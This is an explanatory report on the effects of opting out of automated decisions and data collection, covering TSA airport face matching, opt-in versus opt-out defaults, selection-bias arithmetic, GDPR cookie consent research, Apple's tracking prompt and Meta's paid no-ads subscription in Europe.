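# What happens to systems when people can opt out of AI decisions

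## Opting out of an automated decision and what it can change

Organisations use software to make decisions about people, such as whether a face matches a passport, who gets a job interview, or which benefit claims look fraudulent. Sometimes the software only prepares the decision, but so fully that nobody looks at it again. Some laws and company policies let people opt out of these systems, which include them unless they object. Someone who opts out usually still needs a decision, so the organisation has to make it another way.

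At United States airport checkpoints, for example, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) photographs travellers and uses software to compare each photo with the one on the traveller's identity document. Travellers may decline. *Comply to Fly?* (2025), by Buolamwini, Raman and Dean of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group that wants the programme halted, describes TSA's policy for those who do. The officer must confirm their identity without facial recognition, and the check must not take longer or make them lose their place in line.

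This is a mild case because an officer stands beside the camera. In the strict sense, an automated decision is one that software makes about a person with no meaningful human involvement. To be meaningfully involved, a reviewer has to understand the output, weigh other information and have the authority to change the result. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) describes doctors who were present but not meaningfully involved. A hospital's software had confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation, her doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

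### What a person can refuse

A traveller who declines the photo may be objecting to the collection of data, its use in training a model, or the automated decision itself, here the match. Declining does not fully prevent collection. Ten travellers who answered the Algorithmic Justice League's survey noted that the cameras were aimed at the line and caught their faces in other people's photos, and four noted that officers still scan the photo on the identity document. A traveller at Seattle–Tacoma worried about training and saw no guarantee that TSA would keep the photos away from AI models before deleting them.

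Opting out of an automated decision is separate from opting out of having one's data stored or used. A patient can keep her records out of research while software still sorts her scans, and a loan applicant can insist on a human underwriter while the bank keeps all its data about him.

Only studies of people who refuse the decision itself give direct evidence about opting out of automated decisions, and there are few of them. *Comply to Fly?* draws on 420 accounts of trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025, and 237 of the travellers had asked to opt out. The sample was self-selected, since the accounts came through a campaign that told people about the right to refuse and asked for their stories. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) uses a more controlled method, a conjoint experiment in which people judge invented hiring procedures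 that differ in several features at once. In these procedures, an opt-out gives the applicant human review from the start, while an appeal gives a human re-review afterwards. The experiment tests whether applicants value both more when a human already takes part than when AI decides alone. This method can show what people want from a procedure, but not what happens to an applicant who opts out or to the others in the pool.

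Most of the remaining evidence is about people who withheld their data from collection or training, so it applies to automated decisions only by inference. The effect of people leaving can be calculated in the same way, but their reasons for leaving may differ, since someone who keeps a medical record private need not resemble someone who distrusts a face scanner.

### Why the default matters

An opt-in system leaves people out unless they agree to join. TSA uses facial recognition under both opt-out and opt-in arrangements. Its ordinary checkpoints photograph everyone who does not object, while passengers who want to use the PreCheck Touchless ID lanes must opt in during flight check-in, according to TSA's page on the service.

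Whether a system is opt-in or opt-out determines the outcome for everyone who does nothing, which can be most people. Berry, Ryan and colleagues (2012), in *A randomised controlled trial to compare opt-in and opt-out parental consent*, asked parents of newborns in South Australia to let researchers link their children's vaccination and hospital records. They randomly assigned 564 families to receive a letter that left them out unless they agreed, and 565 to receive one that included them unless they objected. Participation was 21% in the opt-in group, where 120 families agreed, and 96% in the opt-out group, where 25 objected. The remaining 444 opt-in families and 540 opt-out families sent no reply, so the default applied to them. Columbia Business School reports that, across 58 studies with 73,675 participants, preselecting an option shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on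 average, which is between a medium and a large effect by the usual conventions.

The default also changes who takes part. *The Optimal Opt-In Option*, a note in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that opt-out rules for consumer data fail people with little digital literacy, who are less aware of the dangers and less likely to opt out. It argues that this uneven opting out contributes to bias in the algorithms that learn from the data. Its proposed remedies include a mandatory opt-in.

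But opt-in also skews the data. In the South Australian trial, mothers with a university education were 3.4 times as likely to opt in as mothers whose schooling ended by year 10, and the highest-income group was twice as likely as the lowest, according to *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023), a review of 15 studies of health records. The opt-out group had no significant gap by education or income, though with only 25 objectors, the trial could have detected only a large one. Opt-in therefore protects people who would never have noticed they had a choice, but it produces a smaller and probably less representative dataset.

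For the same reason, a low opt-out rate (the share of eligible people who have opted out) is weak evidence that people are content. In the airport survey, 95 of the 420 respondents said they had not known they could refuse, and 99% said no officer had told them aloud that they could.

### Four side effects

When some people opt out, the first effect may be on the data. Selection bias is the error that arises when the people who remain in the data differ from those who left. Poorer data means having fewer records, which happens even if the people who left were typical. This loss is often mild by itself. If 5% of records are lost at random, the margin of error around an average widens by about 2.6%. If 79% are lost, as in the South Australian opt-in group, the margin more than doubles. Both effects are privacy externalities, which are the effects of one person's choice about data on other people.

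Refusals also create work for the staff who handle them, and the cases waiting for a person form a queue. A traveller who refused an automated check in Las Vegas in March 2025 described an officer who closed off her lane with a divider rope, carried the traveller's documents to another lane, came back after five minutes and spent five more examining them. The refusal took ten minutes of the traveller's time, occupied a TSA officer and closed a lane to the people behind the rope. In a busy queue, a few such cases can lengthen the wait for everyone.

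The last effect is a two-tier service, in which quality or price differs between people who accept automation and people who refuse it. This can happen even if nobody treats refusers badly. Travellers who enrol in Touchless ID get dedicated lanes and what TSA calls "the fastest way to verify ID". Fox 32 Chicago's *TSA adding Touchless ID to speed up airport security lines* (2026) reported that the service was planned to reach 65 airports by that spring. A traveller who refuses the camera may get the same check that everyone got ten years ago and still get slower service than enrolled travellers.

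### The arithmetic of leaving

A short formula gives the size of the selection bias. Suppose a share *q* of a population leaves. Call the average of some quantity among those who stay *S*, and the average among those who left *L*. The true average for the whole population weights each group by its size:

true average = (1 − *q*) × *S* + *q* × *L*

An analyst who has only the stayers' records reports *S*. Subtracting the true average from it gives the error:

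*S* − true average = *S* − (1 − *q*) × *S* − *q* × *L* = *q* × (*S* − *L*)

When people leave a set of records, the error in a rate calculated from the remaining records equals the share who left times the difference between the stayers' rate and the leavers' rate. For example, if 5% of people leave, and 10% of stayers and 20% of leavers have a disease, the recorded rate is 10% but the true rate is 10.5%. The error is 0.05 × (10 − 20), or −0.5 percentage points.

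Survey statisticians have long used this formula for people who do not answer. Groves and Couper's *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse* gives an example in which households that answer spend an average of $201 on clothing in a quarter.

| Share missing | Average of those who answer | Average of those missing | True average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $201 | $228 | $202 | −$1.35 |
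| 5% | $201 | $501 | $216 | −$15.00 |
| 40% | $201 | $228 | $212 | −$10.80 |
| 40% | $201 | $501 | $321 | −$120.00 |

If 5% of people are missing and they spend two and a half times as much as everyone else, the average shifts by only 7%. A large missing share can also be harmless if the missing people resemble the rest. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies with very little correlation between the share who did not answer and the size of the bias. It also describes a polling comparison in which a survey with a 25% response rate and a more rigorous one with a 50% rate gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 items.

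The difference term tends to be larger in health data. In one study that de Man and colleagues reviewed, of a New Zealand breast cancer register, 10.4% of patients with invasive cancer did not consent to the use of their records; some had declined, and others may never have received the form. Of these patients, 13% had metastatic disease, cancer that has spread to other organs, compared with 3% of those who consented. The formula gives an error of 0.104 × (3 − 13), or about minus one percentage point. Researchers with only the consenting patients' records would report a metastatic rate of 3% when the true rate is about 4%, understating it by about a quarter.

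A small opt-out rate therefore does harm when the people who leave differ greatly from those who stay, or when the question concerns a small group whose members leave more often than other people. The formula applies separately within each group, with that group's own *q*. If a minority makes up 2% of the population and half of its members leave, the overall opt-out rate can still be 5%. If 10% of the minority members who stay and 20% of those who leave have the disease, the records show a rate of 10% for the minority, while the true rate is 15%.

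Missing answers can also distort comparisons between groups, which matters to anyone checking an automated system for unequal treatment. In another of Groves and Couper's examples, 50% of the respondents in one group of women on welfare have jobs, compared with 30% in another. Suppose that in both groups the women who did not answer are 20 points less likely to work than those who did. If 5% of the first group and half of the second did not answer, the survey shows a gap of 20 points, but the real gap is 29.

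Statisticians can partly correct for opt-outs by giving extra weight to people who stayed and resemble those who left, for instance in age and education. This works when the two groups differ only in traits that the analyst has recorded. In a US survey on adult education, women answered more often than men, and weighting by sex removed the problem. The National Research Council notes that demographic weighting fails for volunteering because volunteers answer surveys more readily than non-volunteers in the same demographic group.

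*L* is hard to measure because it describes people who have left. An organisation knows how many left and what the stayers look like, but has to find out about the leavers some other way. Groves and Couper calculated how many missing people a researcher would need to reach to detect the bias. Seven would be enough in the worst row of the table, while the mildest would require 20,408. A researcher can therefore detect a serious bias if just a few of the people who refused before will now answer a question.

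### A promise of no disadvantage

The White House's Blueprint made a human alternative to automated systems a general principle. Under it, people should be able to opt out in favour of a human "where appropriate" and should "not be disadvantaged for that choice". The human route should be timely and not unreasonably burdensome, and there should also be a fallback for when the automated system fails. In Colorado's unemployment benefits system, which the Blueprint cites as a failure, applicants needed a smartphone to verify their identity, no human option was readily available, and many people lost access to benefits. The Blueprint has no legal force, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and the rules that some US states have since written.

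TSA's policy makes nearly the same promise, and the airport survey suggests that it is hard to keep. Of the 192 travellers who described how officers treated them, 67% reported negative treatment. Twenty-seven said that officers set them aside for extra manual screening after they opted out, and for one of them the delay contributed to a missed flight. Others decided not to refuse because they feared that it would take too long. The true rate of bad treatment is probably lower, because people with a bad story have more reason to fill in an advocacy group's form. Another traveller in Las Vegas that same March told the officer that the photo was optional, heard "That's fine, you just have to tell me", and walked through. Miller (2026), in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*, tells readers that they can refuse "almost certainly without any major repercussions", which could be true even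 if many of them are delayed by ten minutes.

Helpful staff would solve only part of this. An organisation that automates to save money has a reason to keep few staff, so each refusal adds work for a shrinking team. If it hires enough people to make the human route as quick as the automated one, it spends the savings, and the cost falls on all its customers or on taxpayers. Every improvement to the automated route also widens the gap between the two. The Blueprint compares the burden of the human route with that of the automated one, so by its standard a human check that was acceptable last year can become a disadvantage even if it has not changed.

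Opting out can also cause a slower problem by reducing the data a system learns from. If people from one group refuse more often, the system learns less about that group and may make more errors about the members who stayed. Those members are disadvantaged by other people's choices, and the Blueprint's promise covers only those who opt out.

Selection also makes the promise hard to check. Suppose a lender's software approves 80% of applicants, and its staff approve 60% of those who asked for a human. The staff may be harsher, or the people who asked may have had weaker applications, perhaps because they expected the software to reject them. Separating the two explanations takes detailed information about the people who refused the software, some of whom refused in order to keep that information private. The Blueprint calls for operators to publish aggregate statistics on who chooses the human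 alternative, along with average and maximum waiting times for human review. Waiting times are simple to measure, but these statistics don't establish whether someone who refused would have received a better answer from the software.

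## Cookie consent and who stays in the data

In May 2018 the GDPR gave people in the European Union a way to refuse online tracking, while American websites kept tracking visitors by default. Economists used this difference to measure how a dataset changes when some people leave it. These people refused data collection rather than automated decisions, so the evidence about such decisions is mostly indirect. It is most direct for a company whose software chose which visitors would see adverts, because anyone who refused its data collection also avoided its decisions.

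A cookie is a small text file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. It usually holds an identifying number, which the site reads when the browser returns. Other companies with code on the page can set cookies too. These third-party cookies let a company recognise the same browser on many sites and build a history of what its user looked at. A cookie identifies a browser rather than a person. Someone who uses a phone and a laptop has at least two browsers, and someone who deletes her cookies looks like a new visitor the next time she goes to a site.

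The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, requires consent to be informed, specific and unambiguous. Silence, inactivity or a pre-ticked box does not count. This changed cookies from opt-out to opt-in, at least on sites that complied, and led to the consent banner. A typical American notice of the time only told visitors to change their browser settings if they objected.

### Travel websites before and after the GDPR

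In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2022) studied a company whose software runs on the websites of most large online travel agencies in the United States and Europe. Each time a visitor searches for a flight or hotel, the software estimates the probability that she will buy from that site. If the probability is low, the site shows her adverts from competing agencies and airlines, and the company earns money when she clicks on one. A visitor who refuses the company's cookies sends it no data and sees none of its adverts.

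People who refuse cookies disappear from the records, so the economists had to infer their number from the missing data. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over the same weeks in a group affected by a policy and a group that is not. For example, if cookie counts rose by 10% on American sites as summer approached but fell by 3% on European sites, the estimated effect of the law would be a fall of 13 percentage points. The data ran from mid-April to late July 2018 and covered sites in Italy, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain, with the United States, Canada and Russia as the comparison group. The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the law. Using Google search data to adjust for seasonal travel patterns barely changed the results.

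The company saw 12.5% fewer cookies after the GDPR took effect and recorded about 10.7% fewer searches. The 12.5% is not the share of people who refused. Many sites had not yet put up a proper banner, so refusal was probably more common among visitors who saw one. But a person who often clears her cookies is counted several times, so a modest number of such people could account for much of the drop if they refused.

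The cookies that remained lasted longer. Before the law, about 6% of the cookies seen on European sites in a given week appeared again four weeks later. After the law, that share rose by half a percentage point, or about 8%, which made the remaining visitors easier to follow over time.

### How departures cleaned the data

Before 2018, a European who disliked tracking had to protect herself by deleting cookies, browsing in private mode or installing a blocker. Her data still reached the company, but these tools kept changing her identifying number, so each of her searches seemed to come from a new person who never returned.

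Suppose the company has 100 cookies with one search each. Sixty belong to ordinary visitors, 12 of whom will come back and buy. The other 40 were left by people who avoid tracking by switching to new numbers. Some of these people will also buy, but under another number, so the records show 40 visitors who never returned. The software therefore calculates that 12% of visitors with one search buy, when the right figure for the ordinary visitors is 20%. The company can't fix this by throwing out all the single searches, because it would lose the 60 ordinary visitors too.

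Now a cookie banner lets the hidden people refuse tracking. The software no longer receives their 40 fragments, and it finds 12 buyers among the 60 people who remain. It has less data, but its estimate for those people is correct.

People who refused cookies exposed those who agreed, by removing noise that had made them harder to predict. This is an unusual privacy externality, because economic theorists had mostly studied the opposite case, in which people who share their data reveal information about people who do not. Whether it hurts the people who agreed depends on what companies do with the better predictions. Aridor and colleagues think it is harmless or even helpful if companies show more relevant adverts, and harmful if sellers charge each customer the most they will pay.

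To test the explanation, they examined more than three million identifiers from a large hotel website. Their statistical model assumes that disguised visitors always appear to search exactly once, while everyone else's number of searches follows a standard distribution. An excess of single searches therefore indicates disguised visitors. Under the simpler of two distributions, their share of identifiers fell from 48% before the law to 35% after it. Under the more flexible one, which fits the data better, the test found disguised visitors before the law and no clear sign of them afterwards. The pattern across browsers also fits the explanation. Cookies became longer-lived in every major browser except Internet Explorer, which had few tools for blocking cookies and whose users tended to be older.

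### People agree more often on sites they know

A rival explanation, which the economists call selective consent, is that people may accept cookies on sites they use often and refuse them on sites they seldom visit. Casual visitors would then drop out of the data, leaving regulars, whose cookies reappear more often. The data would look more persistent even if nobody had ever avoided tracking by using changing identifiers.

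The two accounts lead to different predictions about advertising. Advertisers paid more for the users who stayed, but they should have paid less if only regulars had stayed, because a travel site's regulars are poor prospects for a competitor's advert.

Still, selective consent seems to explain part of the change. In the simpler version of the model, visitors who were not in disguise averaged 4.4 searches before the law and 5.3 after it, and the end of disguises can't explain that increase. A later experiment also suggests that consent is selective. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, had 563 Americans install a browser extension that showed them cookie banners and, where it could, passed their choices on to the websites. Participants were 3 percentage points more likely to accept all cookies on a site they had heard of, and a further 7 points more likely on one they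 normally visited.

The balance between the two matters outside advertising. Opting out only cleans the data if the people who leave were supplying bad data. Patients and loan applicants can rarely appear in the data as several different people, so their leaving removes little noise.

### What advertisers paid

After the GDPR, clicks on the travel company's adverts fell by 13.5%, and the average bid for a click rose by about 12%. If every click brought in the average bid, revenue would have fallen only slightly. The direct estimate was a fall of about 17%, but it was not statistically significant. By the usual standard, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about a third to a small gain, so they do not show that the company lost no revenue.

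The rise in bids is consistent with cleaner data. Advertisers value a click by the share of clicks that lead to a purchase. Suppose five people click on an advert and three of them buy, but one of the buyers uses a cookie blocker. The advertiser can't connect her purchase to her click, so it sees two sales from five clicks, or 40%. If she instead refuses cookies altogether, she never sees the advert, and the advertiser counts two sales from four clicks, or 50%. Each click now looks more valuable, although the other four people behave the same in both cases.

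Another possibility is that bids rose because advertisers were competing for fewer visitors. Aridor and colleagues doubt this, though they call their evidence on the cause inconclusive. Advertisers set their budgets daily, so scarcity should have raised prices at once, but bids climbed gradually over several weeks. The average number of bidders also fell slightly.

### Why one error measure rose and another did not

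People often worry that opt-outs make predictive software worse. In the travel data, whether opt-outs hurt the software's performance depends on how one measures it.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared gap between each predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a purchase and 0 for no purchase. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen buyer higher than a randomly chosen non-buyer, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. After the GDPR, MSE rose by 0.013, a significant worsening, while AUC rose by 0.012, a slight improvement that could be chance.

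The reason is that the mix of visitors had changed. The share of searches that led to a purchase went up by about 0.9 percentage points, while the average predicted probability hardly moved. Suppose software gives every visitor a 10% chance of buying. If 10% do buy, the error is

0.10 × 0.9² + 0.90 × 0.1² = 0.090

If 12% buy and the software still gives everyone 10%, it becomes

0.12 × 0.9² + 0.88 × 0.1² = 0.106

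Visitors are no harder to tell apart than before, but a larger share of them are buyers, for whom the software's predictions are least accurate. This raises the overall MSE, even though MSE did not rise within either group, buyers or non-buyers. AUC is unaffected because it compares one buyer with one non-buyer, however many there are of each.

Part of the problem is real, though, as slightly more than half of the higher error came from calibration, meaning that the predicted probabilities no longer matched how often people bought. This would not affect a company that only ranks its visitors, but one that shows adverts to everyone with a probability below 5%, for example, would show them to the wrong number of people until its software adjusted. The travel company trained its software on a moving window of recent data, and the error had started to fall before the study ended.

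To estimate the long-run effect, Aridor and colleagues compared websites of different sizes before the law. Their estimates implied that losing a tenth of the searches would lower AUC by less than 0.002, while longer-lived cookies would raise it by 0.013. The gain is uncertain because it comes from comparing different websites, and those with loyal customers may be easier to predict for other reasons. When the economists allowed for fixed differences between websites, the link between longer-lived cookies and AUC shrank and was no longer significant.

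Opt-outs did not degrade the model here, where a large dataset lost about a tenth of its records and much of the lost data was misleading. The company also needed to predict only the behaviour of people who stayed, so it suffered little from the selection bias that arises when people who leave differ from those who stay. That bias would do more harm to the many organisations that must also account for people who opt out, such as a health service that plans for everyone.

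### How many people refuse, and who they are

The American advertising industry set up its own opt-out long before the GDPR. From 2010, its AdChoices programme put a small icon on adverts, linking to a website where people could opt out of targeting based on their browsing. In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), Johnson, Shriver and Du used records from an advertising exchange and found that only 0.23% of adverts shown in the United States went to people who had opted out. An advert shown to one of them earned 52% less, according to *Researchers Find that Cookies Increase Ad Revenue for Online Publishers*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Johnson and colleagues put the loss at about $8.58 in ad spending per American who opted out. This was trivial for the industry as a whole, because halving the price of 0.23% of adverts reduces total revenue by about 0.12%.

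The low rate is due more to the icon than to Americans themselves. Farronato and colleagues randomly varied the banners' design in their experiment. The table shows what participants did during a week of ordinary browsing when the banner showed all the options and when it hid one behind a settings button.

| Banner design | Accepted all | Refused all | Closed the banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All options visible | 61% | 14% | 22% |
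| "Reject all" hidden | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| "Accept all" hidden | 18% | 23% | 52% |

The remaining visits ended in a partial choice. Hiding a button changed behaviour far more than colours or the order of the buttons did.

When people close the banner without choosing, whether they are tracked depends on the default. Most American websites treat closing as acceptance, although 52% of the participants thought it meant refusal. Under the European rule, closing can't count as consent. A banner that hides "reject all" on an American site would therefore yield about 5% outright refusals, while one that hides "accept all" under the European rule would leave about 75% of visits untracked. After correcting for what people thought they were choosing, Farronato and colleagues estimate that about 30% meant to refuse. Their participants were paid volunteers, so the figure for all Americans could differ.

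In *(Un)informed Consent*, a field study from the GDPR's first years, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) reached a more extreme estimate. They concluded that fewer than 0.1% of users would actively agree to third-party cookies if websites strictly followed the GDPR's principles, protecting data by default and asking about each purpose separately.

People who agree to share their data also differ from those who don't. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users how much money they would want to share parts of their Facebook data. Those who asked for the least tended to be younger, poorer and less educated, and they clicked on more adverts. They were also the most easily swayed by how the researchers presented the choice. A company that picks the wording that brings in the most data can therefore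 over-represent them even further.

In simulations based on the experiment, switching from the design that collected the most data to the one that collected the least biased data cut bias by 46.5% on average and data volume by 7.7%. This trade-off can disappear when a design brings in almost everyone, as the opt-out letter did in the South Australian vaccination trial, because few people are then missing from the data.

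### One refusal for every website

Cookie banners also take up time. Participants in the experiment spent about 7.3 seconds on a plain banner and visited 53 different sites in a week. If every site had a banner, that would come to six and a half minutes a week, worth about $4 at the average American wage. Farronato and colleagues calculate that a single choice in the browser would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than the best-designed banners with clear defaults, mostly because of the time saved. In the 2026 version of the work, they estimate that browser-level controls would bring 150% more benefit than banning manipulative designs. These calculations leave out effects on people other than the one choosing, such as the travel sites' remaining visitors becoming easier to track.

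Californians can already refuse this way. With each page request, a browser or extension can send Global Privacy Control, a signal that the user opts out. Businesses that sell personal information, or share it for advertising across websites, must obey the signal. Regulators have been checking whether they do, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's August advisory, *California Privacy Regulators Signal Increased Scrutiny of Opt-Out Preference Signals* (2026).

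The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations (Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS))* (2026), published on 8 October, bars a business that receives an opt-out signal from demanding extra information before honouring it. The signal overrides account settings that allow the sale of a customer's data. The business may point out the conflict and ask for her consent, but if she doesn't consent, it must opt her out and wait at least 12 months before asking again. It must also show her that it has honoured the request. If she belongs to a discount scheme that depends on data sharing, the business may ask whether she intends to leave the scheme. If she doesn't confirm, it may ignore the signal for that scheme.

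A business can apply the signal only to data it can link to the sender, so a customer has to identify herself to refuse completely. In one of the agency's examples, Caleb visits a site without logging in. The business must stop selling the data linked to his browser, but it can't apply his refusal to his account because it doesn't know the account is his. Noelle is logged in, so her refusal also covers her account and any offline sale of her data.

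From 1 January 2027, California's AB 566, the Opt Me Out Act, will require browsers to include a setting that sends the signal. The Box Commons's *Preliminary Comment on CPPA Opt-Out Preference Signals* (2026) predicts that this will extend the signal from a self-selected group to all Californian internet users. That overstates the change, because people will still have to switch the setting on, and nothing will change for those who don't. The law will make refusing much easier, so the refusal rate will probably be well above that of AdChoices, but how far above depends on where browser makers put the setting and whether they mention it.

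### Who paid for Apple's prompt

In 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, a policy that requires iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. About 44% of users agreed as of 2024, according to an industry figure that Farronato and colleagues cite. Apple's wording discourages people from agreeing.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sells online shops "conversion-optimised" adverts, which it aims at people who are likely to buy. To find those people, it needs to know who bought something after seeing earlier adverts, which is much harder once a user refuses tracking. Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, found that the rate at which people clicked on these adverts fell by 37%. Shops moved some of their advertising spending to Google, but those that had depended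 heavily on Meta still lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue relative to shops that had depended on it less. The range reflects different estimation methods.

Smaller shops bore most of the loss. McCarthy, who co-wrote the study, said in Smith Brain Trust (2024) that these shops had been getting a lot of value from Facebook and could not just move their money to another channel: "They just took the hit." The French competition authority has used the findings to rebut Apple's argument that the prompt did not harm advertisers, according to the University of Hamburg Business School's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs*. Because the study compares one group of shops with another, it can't show how much of the lost revenue disappeared and how much went to competitors.

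Refusals hurt here, though the travel company's predictions survived them, probably in part because a larger share of people refused. The travel company lost an eighth of its cookies, while most iPhone users refused Apple's prompt. The kind of data may also have mattered. The travel company could see the search and the purchase on the same website, and its advertisers bid on routes and dates rather than on people's histories. Meta's adverts relied on connecting what a person did in its apps with what she bought elsewhere, which the prompt let her block.

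Other businesses adapted. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, followed the apps in Apple's and Google's stores for 18 months around the change. The number of apps in Apple's store fell but soon recovered, and the researchers found no meaningful change in user engagement or ratings.

*Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues* (Kircher, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) studies an earlier change that gave users no choice. In September 2020 Apple blocked third-party cookies in every iPhone browser. The paper compares adverts on iPhones with adverts on Android phones until autumn 2021, a much longer period than most earlier studies covered. Publishers' revenue per advert on iPhones fell at first and then recovered. On desktop computers, where advertisers could still track most people, it rose for a while, as one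 would expect if advertisers were bidding more for people they could still track. Because the researchers measured revenue per advert, they can't say whether publishers' total income held up. They also suspect that revenue per advert recovered because new tracking methods got around Apple's block. If so, it recovered partly because iPhone users did not get the privacy Apple had promised.

Users may also pay through a higher price for the service. *The Bright Side of the GDPR* (Choe, Matsushima and Shekhar, 2023) models a firm that earns money from both sales and its customers' data. Suppose, using numbers that fit the paper's four-customer illustration, that two people value the service at $3 and two at $2, and that one person in each pair counts sharing data as an 80-cent cost. Each person's data is worth $2 to the firm. While sharing is compulsory, the firm does best by charging $1.20,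 the most that the privacy-minded customer who values the service at $2 will pay. All four buy, and the firm makes $4.80 from sales and $8 from data. When the law lets people buy without sharing, all four are willing to pay at least $2, so the firm raises its price to $2 and makes $8 from sales and $4 from the data of the two who don't mind sharing.

The two refusers break even because they pay 80 cents more and avoid a cost of 80 cents. The other two pay 80 cents more and gain nothing, and the firm's profit falls from $12.80 to $12. If the data were worth nothing to the firm, it would charge $2 both before and after the law. The law would then bring in a fourth customer and leave both the firm and its customers better off. The model therefore predicts the most trouble for services that earn their money from data, and some of those have since started charging only the people who refuse.

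## Paying to refuse tracking, and the service refusers get

Under a model called "consent or pay", a visitor must accept tracking, pay for a version without it, or leave. Ordinary websites that offer this choice, many of them run by news publishers, show it on a screen that researchers call a cookie paywall. Meta brought the model to Facebook and Instagram in Europe in November 2023 and has changed its offer several times since, under pressure from regulators.

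The evidence is again indirect, because these people refused the use of their data, and software still picked the adverts for anyone who had not paid. But the evidence shows what happens when a company charges people to refuse.

### Three sets of prices

Meta's *Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in Europe* (2023) announced on 30 October that people in the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland could keep using the apps free with personalised adverts or, if they were adults, pay monthly to see no adverts. Meta would not use subscribers' information for advertising. It has since changed the monthly prices twice.

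| From | First account, web | First account, phone | Each further account, web | Facebook and Instagram together, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | €9.99 | €12.99 | included | €9.99 |
| 1 March 2024 | €9.99 | €12.99 | €6 | €15.99 |
| 13 November 2024 | €5.99 | €7.99 | €4 | €9.99 |

The phone price is higher because Apple and Google take a fee. Meta presented the last change as a 40% cut, which is right for someone with a single account, but someone who uses both apps on the web is paying the launch price again, about €120 a year. In a compliance summary dated 6 March, Meta (2026) listed the same prices, plus €3 for adding a WhatsApp account.

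Meta still uses subscribers' activity on Facebook and Instagram to choose the posts they see, and argues that the apps would be worse if it didn't. Someone who also objects to this has to rely on another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling.

### Why the Commission fined Meta

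The Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on a few very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. A gatekeeper must get a person's consent before combining her data across its services, and must offer her a less personalised but equivalent alternative if she refuses. On 23 April 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the law, found that Meta's offer broke this rule and fined the company €200 million. In its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the Commission explains that Meta had offered no version that used less data and was otherwise equivalent, and that users could not freely consent to the combination of their data. In a summary, the Commission also cited an imbalance of power between Meta and its users. The decision covers March to November 2024, before Meta added a free option with less personal advertising.

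Lamb (2025), a vice president for legal affairs at Meta, argued the company's case in *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA*. On his reading, the EU's highest court had accepted in July 2023 that a dominant company can obtain valid consent by offering a subscription as the alternative. Data protection authorities in France, Denmark and Germany had supported the same model for other businesses. He complained that Meta was now the only company in Europe that could not use it.

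The legal commentary *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?* explains how the Commission avoids the court's ruling. The Commission interprets the DMA as requiring both consent, as the GDPR defines it, and a separate "specific choice" of a less personalised version. Under this interpretation, if the personalised version is free, the less personalised one must be free too. A court ruling about consent would not settle what the second requirement means. Meta has appealed, arguing among other things that the Commission misread the earlier judgment (MLex, *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court*, 2025).

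Lamb also argued that a social network should be able to charge because people already pay for news, telephone service and broadband, which some would call essential. The comparison is weakest for people who want to leave. A reader who dislikes a newspaper's paywall can usually find the story elsewhere, but a Facebook user who leaves loses contact with friends who stay. She therefore gives up more by refusing than the monthly fee suggests, which is a reason to treat a gatekeeper differently from a newspaper.

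### The free option and how Meta presented it

In November 2024 Meta added a free option with less personalised adverts. It chooses these adverts based on what a person views in the current session, along with their age, location, gender and how they engage with adverts. According to Lamb, this uses almost 90% less data. Meta also introduced ad breaks, adverts that users can't skip for a few seconds.

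Users reached this option only after choosing to see adverts. Between the two choices, Meta showed them a screen with the message that they were "all set". *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), by BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, concludes that the vast majority of users very probably never reached the second choice. BEUC inferred this from the design of the screens, but it fits the banner experiment by Farronato and colleagues, in which people chose an option far less often when it was hidden.

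Meta dropped that screen when it redesigned the process in January 2026. People who choose adverts must now also choose between the personalised and less personalised kinds. Meta planned to send people who had not finished the process two reminders during 2026 that they could dismiss, and a third in January 2027 that they could not. In *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), the Commission described this as the first time Meta's networks had offered such a choice, so it evidently did not count the 2024 version.

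BEUC still objects to several features. The free, less personalised option appears only on a later screen, so people can pay to avoid adverts without learning that it exists. Personalised adverts are probably preselected, since Meta carries over the setting from the earlier process, in which most people never made a choice. That would make personalised adverts opt-out, when the law meant them to be opt-in. Check My Ads (2026), an advertising watchdog, published an open letter calling for all three options on the first screen and no preselection.

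Meta predicted in 2024 that most people would keep personalised adverts. In May 2026 the Commission had not yet gathered evidence on how many had taken the new option. It said that a "significant percentage" of users had refused when Alphabet and Microsoft asked to combine their data across services, but gave no number. Refusing is free there, so those refusals are weak evidence of how many people would refuse at €5.99 a month.

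### What people do at a cookie paywall

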